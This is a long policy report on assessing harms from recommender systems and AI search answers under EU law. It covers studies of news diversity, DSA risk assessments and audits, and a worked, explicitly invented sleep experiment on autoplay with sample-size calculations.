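An answer written by a search engine's software is harder to divide into ranking and content than a list of links. Suppose a medical page says that a painkiller is safe at a certain dose except for people with liver disease, and the answer leaves out the exception. The page is correct, and the search engine was right to choose it. The harm comes from a new sentence that the software wrote. Removing the page from the catalogue or changing the order of the results might not prevent the error.

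It helps to separate three decisions behind a search engine's written answer. Choosing the sources is a kind of ranking. Deciding whether to show an answer is a presentation choice, like autoplay, and a company can test it by switching answers off for some users. Writing the text is closer to publishing, because it creates an item that was not in the catalogue. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest experiments that would show which decision had which effect by keeping the query and source articles the same while separately varying the answer's text and the placement of its citations.

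Google's choice of when to show an AI overview can be important in itself. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) warns that Google may be making undisclosed editorial choices when it withholds overviews on some kinds of topic. Withholding them on medical questions, for example, could prevent errors, but outsiders can't judge the choice if they don't know the rule. The study also notes that questions in ordinary language are far more likely to produce an overview than short keyword searches. Less experienced searchers may therefore see more overviews.

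*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes two randomised experiments in which people using search tools based on language models finished tasks in half the time and with fewer queries. When the model was correct, their answers were about as accurate as those of people using ordinary search. The same review cites a large experiment in which adding references increased people's trust in AI answers, even when the references were wrong or invented, so references are a weak safeguard unless people open them.

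*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed the browsing of a panel of users, with results pages collected in April 2025. About 18% of searches produced an AI overview, and users very rarely clicked on the sources it cited. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after visiting a page with an overview.

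The overviews probably do not explain the whole difference of 7 percentage points. They tend to appear for questions, and a question with a short answer may need no click anyway. If overviews caused the whole difference, 1,000 results pages would produce about 137 clicks instead of 150, a loss of 8%. The loss would grow if Google showed overviews more often, and it would be much larger for sites that mainly answer questions.

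Lost visits harm publishers first. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* points out that if Google keeps selling advertisements on pages with overviews, publishers lose income and Google does not. Readers could be harmed later if publishers then produce fewer of the articles that the answers summarise. AI search may also change which sites get the remaining visits. According to *The Rise of AI Search*, it refers people to the 1,000 most popular websites more often than traditional search does, and to less popular ones less often.

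An error rate alone would not measure the harm from answers about health. In an invented example, ten million people each see an answer about medicines, 1% of the answers contain a dangerous mistake, and 5% of the people who see a mistake act on it, so 5,000 people act on one. If links and warnings halved that 5%, the number would fall to 2,500, even though the answers would be no more accurate. An assessment would also need to compare the harm with that from ordinary search results, which contain bad medical advice too.

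Answers can also carry political bias, although it is unclear how much they add to the effect of a biased list of results. In an experiment in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, 421 people researched candidates using biased search results, and about half also saw an answer box with the same bias. Votes for the favoured candidate rose by 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who saw the box clicked on 21% fewer results, so they were less likely to come across a page that contradicted it.

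### News algorithms and editors

*Do not blame it on the algorithm* (Möller et al., 2018) compared the articles selected by several news recommenders with those chosen by editors, and found the selections about as diverse. Editors' choices are therefore a useful baseline for assessing the common concern that algorithms narrow what each person reads. However, the study measured what the algorithms selected, not what people went on to read. It also covered only one news site, where journalists had already produced or chosen every article.

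"Diverse" can mean several things. In *Recommenders with a mission* (2021), Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed a set of measures that depend on what a news service is meant to do for democracy. One of them, fragmentation, captures how far different readers' news diverges. A convenient way to calculate it is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* and *q* are the shares of each topic in two readers' recommendations, and *m* is the average of the two, then:

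Fragmentation = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

Fragmentation is 0 if both readers get the same mix of topics and 1 if they have no topic in common. Suppose one reader's recommendations are half about an election and half about a flood, and the other's are half about the election and half about football. The average mix is one-half election, one-quarter flood and one-quarter football. The first reader's divergence from the average mix is ½ log₂(0.5/0.5) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5. The second reader's is the same, so fragmentation, the average of the two, is 0.5.

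If the second reader saw news of the flood instead of football, fragmentation would fall to 0, although each reader would still see two topics. Whether that would be an improvement depends on the service's purpose. A public broadcaster might want everyone to hear about the flood, while a sports app would have no reason to.

Lee and colleagues measured both variety and overlap in a field experiment with 37,561 people who used *The Washington Post*'s own search in October and early November 2024. The *Post* randomly assigned 10,922 of them, at their first search, to see an AI answer citing up to five articles above the ordinary results. The others saw only the ordinary results. Both groups searched the same archive, so the experiment isolates the effect of adding answers with citations.

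| Outcome | Ordinary results | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Effective number of topics across all readers | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Average share of a reader's consumption on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% |
| Readers reached by widely read topics | 37% | 55% |

The effective number of topics is a measure similar to Netflix's effective catalogue size. Each reader covered more topics, and readers also had more in common. Both results were the opposite of those from Spotify's podcast experiment.

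But Lee and colleagues counted an answer as consumed if it appeared on the screen, whether or not the person read it, and inferred its topics from the articles it cited. An answer that summarises five articles will nearly always cover more topics than the one article a person might have opened. When they counted only the articles that people opened, individual variety did not differ significantly between the groups. By that count, widely read topics reached 35.1% of people who got AI answers and 36.9% of the others. The gains in individual variety and shared information therefore depend on people reading the answers.

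The total number of articles people opened changed little. People with AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened about 6% more articles overall (0.82 × 1.29 ≈ 1.06). They may have searched more because the answers made them curious, or because the answers didn't tell them what they wanted to know. The experiment did not measure satisfaction or the summaries' accuracy. Lee and colleagues warn that a summary can cover many topics and still leave out qualifications or hide disagreement.

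### Preferences, recommendations and clicks

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared three ways of describing readers' interests on a mobile news app: by what readers said they wanted, by what the app showed them and by what they opened. The audit, released in October 2026, used logs from January to June that year, with 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks.

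Users' stated interests roughly predicted what they read. For 77% of users, the category they clicked most was among the interests they had listed. When Park shuffled the lists between users, the match was still 62%, because many people list popular categories. The overlap between users' listed interests and their three most-clicked categories averaged only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 for the shuffled lists.

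The recommendations accounted for few of the clicks. Park could compare 11,440 clicks with a list of articles recommended to the same person on the same day, and 11.3% of the clicked articles were on the list. Lists drawn at random from all the articles the app recommended to anyone that day would be expected to include 9.1%. About 65% of all clicks came through sections of headlines, so an assessor who examined only the personalised list would miss most of how people reached articles on this app.

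The articles users read looked much less varied than the ones recommended to them. The largest category made up 37% of recommended items but 69% of clicks. Part of this gap arises because someone who opens three articles can't cover more than three categories, while a list of 60 recommendations can cover many. Park corrected for this by repeatedly drawing a random sample of each user's recommendations, with as many articles as that user had clicked.

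On one measure of variety, normalised entropy, the correction reduced the gap to 0.032 among people with at least five clicks, and to almost nothing among those with at least ten. A gap remained in concentration, measured by the sum of squared shares as in the Netflix experiment. Among the 251 users with the fullest records, the sum was 0.082 higher for clicks than for equally small samples of recommendations. That is about the difference between someone who divides her reading equally between two categories (0.50) and someone who divides it 70 to 30 (0.58).

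Park states that the study is observational and cannot establish the causal effects of ranking, interface design or recommendations. The logs don't show whether a recommended article appeared on a user's screen, whether she saw it before clicking on it, or how much of any article she read. Like Robertson and colleagues' study of Google, the audit suggests that people choose a narrower range than the service offers them. But headline sections are also ranked, and their order may have influenced many of those choices.

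### Publishers' own sites and aggregators

A newspaper's own site ranks articles that its editors commissioned or accepted, so if its recommender favours one article, another from the same newspaper loses readers. An aggregator such as Google News or Apple News ranks many publishers' work, so its algorithm also influences which publishers get readers and income. An aggregator's selection can cover many topics but few publishers, or many publishers but few topics. For example, it could show politics, science and sport articles from a single publisher, or articles from ten publishers about the same political story.

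In *Auditing News Curation Systems* (2020), Bandy and Diakopoulos compared Apple News's Top Stories, which editors chose, with its Trending Stories, which an algorithm chose. The editors' selection was spread more evenly across publishers. This differs from what Möller and colleagues found, but they studied one publisher's site and measured the diversity of the articles. The Apple News algorithm did very little personalising, so tailoring the news to each reader can't explain its narrower range of publishers.

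The results from the *Post* may not carry over to aggregators either. All the extra searches in that experiment were in the newspaper's archive, so any article people opened was the *Post*'s. Lee and colleagues warn that on Google or Perplexity, an AI search service, more searching might increase use of the service without sending publishers more readers. Wider coverage of topics could also come with heavier reliance on a few sources. To find out, an aggregator would have to repeat the experiment and count each publisher's citations and visits separately.

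## What a harm assessment involves and what the first ones showed

Netflix and Spotify already run experiments that could detect some harms, but they mostly use them to measure viewing and listening. Requiring them to write harm assessments makes sense only if assessments find harm and lead companies to reduce it. The fourth claim is that they do, and that the benefit justifies the cost. The largest online platforms and search engines in the EU have had to write assessments since 2023, so there is evidence to judge this by. Most of it concerns social media, online shops and pornography sites. It includes Google Search and Bing, but not Netflix or Spotify.

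### Assessments, audits and other kinds of review

A harm assessment is easy to confuse with other ways of holding a company to account.

| Kind of review | Question | Who answers it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm assessment | What harm could the system do, and what would reduce it? | Usually the operator | Before big changes, then regularly |
| Audit | Did the operator carry out its assessment or legal duty properly? | Someone other than the operator | Afterwards |
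| Prior approval | May the operator release the system at all? | A regulator | Before release |
| Transparency report | What did the operator do, and how often? | The operator | Regularly |
| Liability | Does the operator owe someone compensation? | A court | After an injury |
| Content rule | Is this item allowed? | Lawmakers, platforms and courts | Whenever the item appears |

New medicines generally need prior approval. The DSA requires companies to assess some new features before launch, but not to get a regulator's permission. The suit over "13 Reasons Why" was a liability claim about one death, whereas an assessment can examine rates of harm. A content rule would require someone to judge programmes, but an assessor can study autoplay without doing so.

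Transparency figures often describe what a company did. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) gives the example of TikTok, which labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026. Without the total number of AI-generated videos on TikTok, nobody can tell whether it labelled most of them. The figure also doesn't show whether the labels stopped anyone being deceived.

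Researchers also use the word "audit" for testing an algorithm from outside, for example with fake accounts. Such tests can supply evidence for an assessment or for an audit in the legal sense.

### The yearly cycle under the DSA

Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest services to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that arise from how their services work and how people use them. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, a summary by a law professor, sets out the four categories of risk:

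- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being

Lost sleep and false beliefs about medicines belong in the last category. Biased search results about candidates come under elections, and a narrower range of news might come under the right to information. The concentration of listening on fewer musicians doesn't fit neatly into any category, so a company could probably leave it out.

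The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the European Commission, describes the cycle in its second overview of systemic risks. In outline, it has five parts:

1. Assessment (Article 34). The company assesses its risks at least once a year, and also before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. It has to consider how its recommender, moderation, advertising and use of data affect each risk.
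2. Mitigation (Article 35). The company takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found, and considers what those measures will do to rights such as free expression.
3. Audit (Article 37). An independent firm, which the company chooses and pays, checks each year whether the company has met its duties. The company then has a month to report how it is acting on the firm's recommendations.
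4. Access to data (Article 40). Regulators can demand the data they need to check compliance. Researchers whom regulators have vetted can request data to study systemic risks and the measures against them.
5. Publication (Article 42). The company sends its assessment and the audit report to regulators and publishes them, usually without the confidential parts.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach. But as *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) points out, the law does not specify how to conduct an assessment, which rights to put first or which indicators would credibly show an infringement. Under the law's preamble, companies should rely on the best available science and test their assumptions with the people most affected.

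### From a broad risk to a testable scenario

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) proposes breaking broad risks such as "negative effects on well-being", which nobody can measure as a whole, into specific scenarios. The method has four steps: learn how the platform works and bring in the right people, define scenarios and decide which matter most, measure, and evaluate the results in a report that others can use to repeat the work.

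A scenario describes who is affected, their characteristics, the harm they suffer, the platform's part in it and the possible wider effect. In the main example, the affected person is a TikTok user in her early twenties who is going through a personal crisis. The recommender behind the "For You" feed shows her far too many videos about self-harm, which might worsen a wider mental health crisis among young adults.

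Many assessors rank risks by multiplying probability by severity. Meßmer and Degeling reject this because they think putting a number on damage to someone's self-esteem is too subjective. They would sort scenarios into high and normal priority, according to how many people are affected, whether the harm is reversible and what safeguards exist. A fake medicine that poisons a few people would be high priority because the damage is permanent. This is a sensible way to decide what to study first, but numbers are hard to avoid in the study itself. To find out whether one ranking makes people sleep less than another, an assessor has to measure sleep.

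For the TikTok scenario, they consider three measurements:

- collecting search results for terms related to self-harm over 30 days
- running fake accounts that scroll for an hour a day and pause on videos about depression
- surveying 1,000 regular users

They suggest that collecting videos and surveying users could be enough to understand the recommender's impact. That seems too optimistic. The collection would show what is on TikTok, and the survey would show what users believe about it, but neither compares two rankings. Fake accounts can show how quickly the feed fills with such videos, but not whether watching them makes people depressed.

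Their paper also describes a better design. When Twitter introduced its personalised home timeline in 2016, it kept the feature from a randomly chosen control group, which nobody outside the company could have done. Huszár and colleagues later compared the groups and found that personalisation amplified mainstream right-wing posts more than left-wing ones, although they couldn't explain why.

Meßmer and Degeling also recommend measuring again after a company has tried to fix the problem, and they warn that a fix can spoil the measurement. If a platform bans the hashtags that researchers use to count self-harm videos, the count will fall even if users have moved to other hashtags.

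### What the search engines reported

The Board reviewed assessments from only two search engines, Google Search and Bing, for its 2026 overview. On risks to children, the overview quotes Google's 2025 assessment, which considered both addictive use and unnecessary limits on children's access to Search. The risk Google rated highest before safeguards was that children would use services despite being under the minimum age and come across harmful material.

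The Board summarises how search engines deal with risks without naming the company behind each measure. Some rank and filter results to reduce exposure to harmful pages, and avoid removing results broadly. Some employ human raters to test and improve the algorithm, and some put official sources first when people search for election terms. For searches about suicide or eating disorders, some show high-authority pages and encourage people to contact family, friends or a mental health professional.

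These measures use ranking mainly as a remedy, which is reasonable because a search engine doesn't control what others publish, and moving a page down leaves it available to anyone determined to find it. But ranking can also create risk, as the experiments on undecided voters showed. The Board gives no figures for how much any of the measures changed what people saw or believed.

### Three rounds of reports

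The Board published its first overview in November 2025. Scott writes in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025) that it mostly restated what companies and outside groups had already said, and that regulators still depended on companies to flag potential problems. In *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025), Poland's communications regulator, UKE, described the overview as presenting effective measures, but the Board says it did not single out any measure as good practice.

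The second overview is equally cautious. It covers only the risk of harm, not harm that has occurred, and warns that companies may adopt a measure widely because it is cheap, whether or not it works well. The Board writes that recommenders built around engagement may lead to addiction-like behaviour "even in the absence of harmful content". If that is right, Netflix couldn't dismiss the risk by pointing out that it has vetted every title. However, the statement draws on what companies, researchers and campaigners reported, and most of their examples concern social media.

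Companies are hard to compare. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) looked at early assessments from eight platforms and found that each reported risk in its own way, apart from Facebook and Instagram, which share an owner. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive change between the first two rounds of assessments in how companies handled risks to elections and public debate.

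The assessments have changed more in how they cover risks to children. Scott and Jahangir report that in 2026 most companies compared their child protection measures with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, which they had not done the year before. Snapchat added risks to its list, including the recruitment of children into crime. Even so, Scott and Jahangir conclude that the documents don't show whether companies are keeping users safe.

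A company can acknowledge a risk and still be accused of failing to address it, as TikTok's case shows. Its 2025 assessment, which the Board quotes, acknowledged that some kinds of video might be fine occasionally but "problematic if viewed repeatedly". On 6 November 2026, the European Commission provisionally found that the more users interact with videos about sadness or body image, the more of them TikTok's feed recommends (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the Commission thinks TikTok failed to mitigate this risk or adequately assess how the design of its recommender creates or worsens it. In February the Commission had raised similar concerns about TikTok's autoplay and infinite scroll.

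Regulators can therefore act against a poor assessment. The Commission made the first final decision of this kind in May 2026, when it concluded that the shopping site Temu had not diligently assessed the risk of illegal products. But that case is about illegal goods, which are much easier to identify than lost sleep or low mood.

### What the auditors checked

Firms used to auditing financial accounts and computer controls had to audit recommenders that change constantly. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares four audit reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. One duty it examines is letting users choose or modify their recommendations.

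| Service | Auditor | How the auditor checked the user's control |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Confirmed that the option was available and easy to reach |
| TikTok | KPMG | Looked for evidence that the settings worked throughout the period, and could not get enough |

For YouTube, EY checked what a button did, but for Meta it confirmed only that a button existed, which is a much weaker test. The auditors also differed in how they checked which users were children. The DSA bans platforms from showing advertising based on profiling to anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. EY accepted the ages that Facebook users gave. For YouTube, EY said it had validated the sorting of adults and minors "with reasonable accuracy", but it published no accuracy figure.

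Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones despite similar difficulties. If that pattern continues, companies will have a reason to hire auditors who look less closely. The comparison covers only four reports, and the confidential versions may describe more testing. It also leaves out the auditors' checks on the risk assessments.

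The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* examined first-round audits of a wider group of platforms. It found that companies often defined the law's undefined terms themselves. A company that does this can partly choose the standard it has to meet. For example, the law requires the option to change recommendations to be "directly and easily accessible". Snap took "easily accessible" to mean available to all users, while Pinterest described a pop-up on the home page and a setting a few clicks away. TikTok's definition was blacked out, and the audits of YouTube and X gave none.

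The institute also found little sign that auditors had used the platforms' own data on user behavior. The auditors did not explain, for instance, whether they had considered how recommenders weight different signals. At X, the auditor cut back its planned testing because the experts it needed were unavailable.

The institute and Solarova and colleagues seem to disagree about what TikTok's auditor found. The institute quotes the auditor as having determined that the user's options did alter the recommendations, while Solarova and colleagues quote it as unable to determine this for the entire period. Both could be right if the auditor found that the settings worked when it tested them but had no evidence for the rest of the year.

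To cover longer periods, Solarova and colleagues propose simulated users. In their example, fake accounts with the same interests but different ages use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and the researchers count how many advertisements match those interests. They would conclude that a platform profiles minors if the minors' accounts did not see significantly fewer matching advertisements than the adults' accounts. This inference is backwards, because researchers who used too few accounts would rarely find a significant difference and would conclude that almost every platform profiles minors.

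### The charge of audit-washing

Before the first DSA audits, Meßmer and Degeling warned of "audit-washing", in which companies use audits to make their practices look legitimate while avoiding responsibility. They expected that auditors would mainly check whether a company had carried out and documented an assessment, not whether the assessment was valid. Companies also choose and pay their own auditors, which adds to the worry.

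Some audits have gone against the platform, however. FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row, according to Scott and Jahangir. Pornhub had refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy, but FTI rejected the argument. Pornhub's refusal after the first adverse audit shows that an honest audit may change nothing until a regulator acts on it.

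The main reply to the charge is that standards develop through early rounds like these. The Knight-Georgetown Institute accepts that companies, regulators and outside groups have to experiment at first, and that variety helps them find out which methods work. It considers YouTube's before-and-after comparison the most robust and would like other auditors to adopt it. This defence of the first round is fair, but it weakens each year that companies and auditors keep using incompatible methods. The growing use of the guidelines on children supports the reply, but the lack of progress on elections counts against it.

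Neither side can cite much evidence about harm itself. The reports cover risks, measures and compliance, but don't describe a case in which a company measured people's sleep, health or knowledge, changed its ranking, and measured again. Nothing about recommenders prevents such an assessment.

### Assessing autoplay and the next title

Suppose a video-on-demand service with 20 million members assesses autoplay and the algorithm that picks which title to offer when a film or series ends. The figures that follow are invented.

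The scenario concerns adults who often watch after 11 p.m. and have to get up for work. Autoplay and a tempting next title keep them watching, so they sleep less, and a larger share of the population is short of sleep.

The main outcome is average nightly sleep over eight weeks, recorded by wristband so that the results don't depend on people's memories or their opinions of autoplay. The company also records the share of people who average less than six hours, because an average can hide serious harm to a minority. It commits to both outcomes in advance so that it can't later pick whichever looks better. Sleep records are sensitive, and a company that identifies systemic risks will probably also need a separate data protection assessment, according to *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) from the EDPB, the body of EU data protection authorities.

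Each feature needs its own baseline. The baseline for autoplay is a pause until the viewer presses play, and the baseline for the personalised next title is the most popular title in the same genre, which is the same for everyone. The company recruits 80,000 late-night viewers, one per household, and randomly divides them into four equal groups. One group keeps the normal service. The other three are holdout groups. The company withholds autoplay from the first, personalised next titles from the second and both from the third.

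| Average minutes of sleep a night | Personalised next title | Same next title for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay on | 415.0 | 415.6 |
| Autoplay off | 417.4 | 417.6 |

Averaged across each row, sleep was 2.2 minutes longer for people without autoplay. If sleep has a standard deviation of one hour, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 3.0 minutes, so the effect is unlikely to be chance. Averaged down each column, sleep was 0.4 minutes longer for people without personalised next titles, with an interval from −0.4 to 1.2. The company has therefore found that autoplay reduces sleep. Its next-title algorithm may also reduce sleep, but any average loss is probably no more than about a minute.

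Among people with autoplay, 17.8% averaged less than six hours' sleep, compared with 16.9% of those without it, a difference of nine people in every 1,000.

Removing autoplay altogether would annoy many members, since about half the people who went without it in the Netflix experiment wanted it back. As a proportionate remedy, the company instead switches it off by default after 11 p.m. and lets viewers turn it on again with one press.

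It then runs another randomised test, comparing the new default with the old one. Sleep rises by only 1.5 minutes this time, because some people turn autoplay back on. The retest is essential because remedies can backfire, as the celebrity bedtime clips did by increasing late-night use. The retest also has to measure sleep again, not just viewing, since people might stop watching at 11 p.m. and open another app.

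An auditor could check that the company assigned people at random, that similar numbers dropped out of each group, that the company reported the outcomes it had promised to report, and that it introduced the new default for everyone.

### How many people the test needs

The number of participants depends mostly on the size of the effect. Let *d* be the effect in standard deviations and *n* the number of people in each of two groups. Chance differences between the group averages have a standard error of √(2/*n*). For a result to count as significant at the 5% level, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that. So *d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*), which rearranges to:

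*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

For the earlier example of a shift of 0.02 standard deviations, this gives 15.68 / 0.0004 = 39,200 people in each group, or 78,400 in all. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people.

| Effect on nightly sleep | In standard deviations | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 72 seconds | 0.02 | 39,200 |
| 3 minutes | 0.05 | 6,272 |
| 6 minutes | 0.10 | 1,568 |
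| 38 minutes | 0.64 | 38 |

The last row shows the smallest effect on sleep that an experiment the size of the Netflix autoplay one could reliably detect.

If half the participants never use autoplay, the average effect halves and each group needs 156,800 people. This is why the invented service recruited late-night viewers. Recording everyone's sleep before the test reduces the number needed. If the earlier and later figures have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the requirement to about 20,000 people per group.

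Some civil society groups told the Board that features which are harmless separately may be harmful in combination. In the invented test, that would mean autoplay reduces sleep more when the next title is personalised. Detecting this difference between autoplay's effects under the two rankings takes four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

A service with 20 million members could get 78,400 participants by enrolling 0.4% of them. Outside researchers would struggle to recruit that many, and they can't change how the service picks the next title. If the company has already run a suitable experiment, researchers could use Article 40 to request the records of who was in which group and combine them with sleep data from consenting members. If the company has never varied the ranking, researchers can't measure its effect from the company's data, so in practice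 the company has to run the test itself.

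## Which services the law covers

No EU law requires Netflix to run a test like the one in the autoplay example. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires Google Search, Bing and YouTube to assess their systemic risks every year. Netflix has no such duty, although it also ranks items for tens of millions of Europeans. This is mainly because the DSA regulates companies that carry other people's material, and Netflix selects the titles it offers.

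### How the DSA defines a platform

The duty to assess systemic risks applies to an online platform if it meets five conditions:

1. It stores material that its users supply, at their request.
2. It makes that material available to the public, also at their request.
3. Doing so is more than a minor feature of some other service.
4. It averages at least 45 million active users a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population.
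5. The European Commission has designated it as a very large online platform.

YouTube meets all five. "Users" here include businesses, so a television channel that uploads clips to YouTube counts as one.

Netflix fails the first condition because it licenses or commissions every title. It would probably meet the size requirement, since it had about 101 million paying memberships in Europe, the Middle East and Africa at the end of 2024, and several people often share one membership.

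A newspaper's articles also fail the first condition. Users do supply the comments, but the DSA's preamble gives a newspaper's comment section as an example of a minor feature that doesn't make the whole site a platform. The law firm Goodwin (2025) therefore counts streaming services, and news sites with comment sections, among those largely outside the DSA.

Search engines have their own definition because they don't store web pages at anyone's request. A search engine must let people search, in principle, all websites, on any subject. The same threshold of 45 million users applies. Netflix's search box covers only Netflix's catalogue, so it doesn't count as a search engine. The DSA defines a recommender system as something "used by an online platform", so the software that chooses films for Netflix's home page is not a recommender system under the DSA.

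The definition made sense for the DSA's original problem. Under an older EU rule that the DSA keeps, a company that stores other people's material is usually not liable for it until it learns that the material is illegal. A company that selects its own programmes has no such protection. Lawmakers therefore had good reason to ask YouTube, but little reason to ask Netflix, how it deals with illegal uploads.

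That reasoning works less well for lost sleep. In the Netflix experiment, autoplay lengthened viewing even though Netflix had approved every title, because the feature doesn't depend on who supplied the next episode. The DSA therefore leaves out Netflix, for which there is direct experimental evidence of longer viewing, but covers several services for which that evidence is weaker.

### Spotify's songs and podcasts

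Spotify is harder to classify because it has both kinds of material. Anyone can upload a podcast through its tools for creators, and Spotify stores the episodes and makes them public at these users' request. Podcasts are also too prominent in the app to be a minor feature, so Spotify looks like an online platform, at least for podcasts.

Spotify gets its songs under licences from labels and distributors, which makes its music side look more like Netflix. But an independent musician can pay a distributor a small fee to deliver almost any song, so a regulator could argue that the distributor is a business user asking Spotify to host the track. The spam Spotify has had to remove supports this argument, because it suggests nobody there selects songs the way people at Netflix select films. Spotify could answer that it obtains songs by contract and pays for them, which YouTube doesn't do for most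 uploads. The DSA's definition doesn't settle the question.

Even if only podcasts count, someone has to work out how many users they have. The DSA counts a person as an active user of a platform if she has asked it to host something or been "exposed" to what it hosts. She doesn't have to press play. Suppose a service like Spotify has 120 million monthly users in the EU. These invented figures show how much depends on the method:

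| Who counts as a user of the podcast platform | Monthly users | Over 45 million? |
|---|---|---|
| People who play an uploaded podcast | 30 million | No |
| People who see one on the home page | 72 million | Yes |
| Everyone, because the service can't tell who saw one | 120 million | Yes |

The EU's General Court dealt with a similar problem in September 2025, in a case about the fashion retailer Zalando. Zalando sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, and only the other sellers' listings make it a platform. Zalando argued that far fewer than 45 million people used those listings. The court ruled that the Commission could count all of the company's more than 83 million users, because Zalando couldn't show which of them had seen only its own goods. Zalando said it would appeal.

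Spotify can probably separate its users more easily, since it logs what it recommends. But the DSA's wording would require it to count everyone who saw an uploaded podcast, and Spotify puts podcasts on its home page. The Commission hasn't designated Spotify, so for now it has no duty to assess systemic risks.

A designation based on podcasts alone would also leave it unclear how much of Spotify's music service the assessment must cover. The duty covers risks from the design of the service and its "related systems", and Spotify's home page mixes songs with shows, so it would be difficult to assess the podcasts on that page separately. But Discovery Mode concerns only songs, so Spotify could argue that its assessment need not cover paid promotion or musicians' prospects.

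The DSA still imposes some duties on platforms below the threshold, except the smallest. They must explain the main factors behind their recommendations. They must also protect the privacy, safety and security of any minors who can use them, as *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) notes. Neither duty requires a yearly published assessment.

### AI search

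A chatbot that searches the web and writes an answer may well count as a search engine under the DSA, whose definition allows results "in any format". OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over twice the DSA's size threshold.

A company's duty to assess harm begins four months after the Commission notifies it of its designation. The European Board for Digital Services reviewed search engines' assessments for its 2026 overview, and none came from a separate AI search service. However, a service designated during 2026 might not have completed an assessment in time to be included.

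Google has to assess the risks of its AI Overviews because they are part of Google Search. This includes the risks of a written answer about medicines that appears above its links. A company whose chatbot gives the same answer from the same web pages has no such duty until the Commission designates it.

### The separate rules for video on demand

A separate EU law, the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, covers video-on-demand services, and member states put it into effect through national legislation. The directive defines such a service partly by the company's editorial responsibility for what it offers.

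Broadcasters and streaming companies consider these rules stricter than those for video-sharing platforms. ACT (2025), the association of commercial television and video-on-demand companies in Europe, told the Commission that its members work in a "highly regulated, low-risk environment", with curated content, PIN codes, warnings and limits on advertising to protect minors. It argued that video-sharing platforms such as YouTube need only take "appropriate measures".

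That fairly describes how the law treats individual programmes. But a service can meet all these requirements and still cause the harm in the earlier example, where a recommender steers a distressing drama towards the adults it affects most. The drama may carry the correct rating and warning. The rules for protecting minors would not require the company to check who its algorithm shows the drama to, and these viewers are adults.

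The directive does regulate the ranking of licensed titles, but its aim is to support European culture. On-demand services have to make European works at least 30% of their catalogues and give them prominence, for instance with a dedicated row on the home page. There are exceptions for services with a small audience or turnover. The rule doesn't require anyone to measure harm.

The directive also requires the Commission to evaluate it by 19 December 2026 and, if appropriate, to propose changes. The rules now in force contain no assessment duty for on-demand services, but a revision could add one without stretching the DSA's definition of a platform.

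### Two laws that apply to every kind of service

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation of artificial intelligence, sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Their makers must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. MLex's *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions* reports that lawmakers negotiating the Act rejected an amendment that would have added large platforms' recommenders to the high-risk list. The amendment, as worded in the European Parliament's 2023 text, covered only social media platforms already designated under the DSA, and only their recommendations of material from users, so it would not have applied to Netflix.

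MLex adds that the high-risk rules might still cover recommenders in another way, and its title points to the provisions on self-employment. These deal with AI that makes decisions about people's work, such as allocating tasks or evaluating performance. A musician whose income depends on Spotify's ranking might argue that they apply to her. This argument seems weak, because Spotify's recommender predicts what listeners want and doesn't assign work. If it succeeded, the rules would protect creators but wouldn't directly address harm to listeners' sleep.

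Netflix and Spotify must obey the AI Act's bans. One forbids AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Another forbids AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. But a company can comply with these bans without studying what its recommender does.

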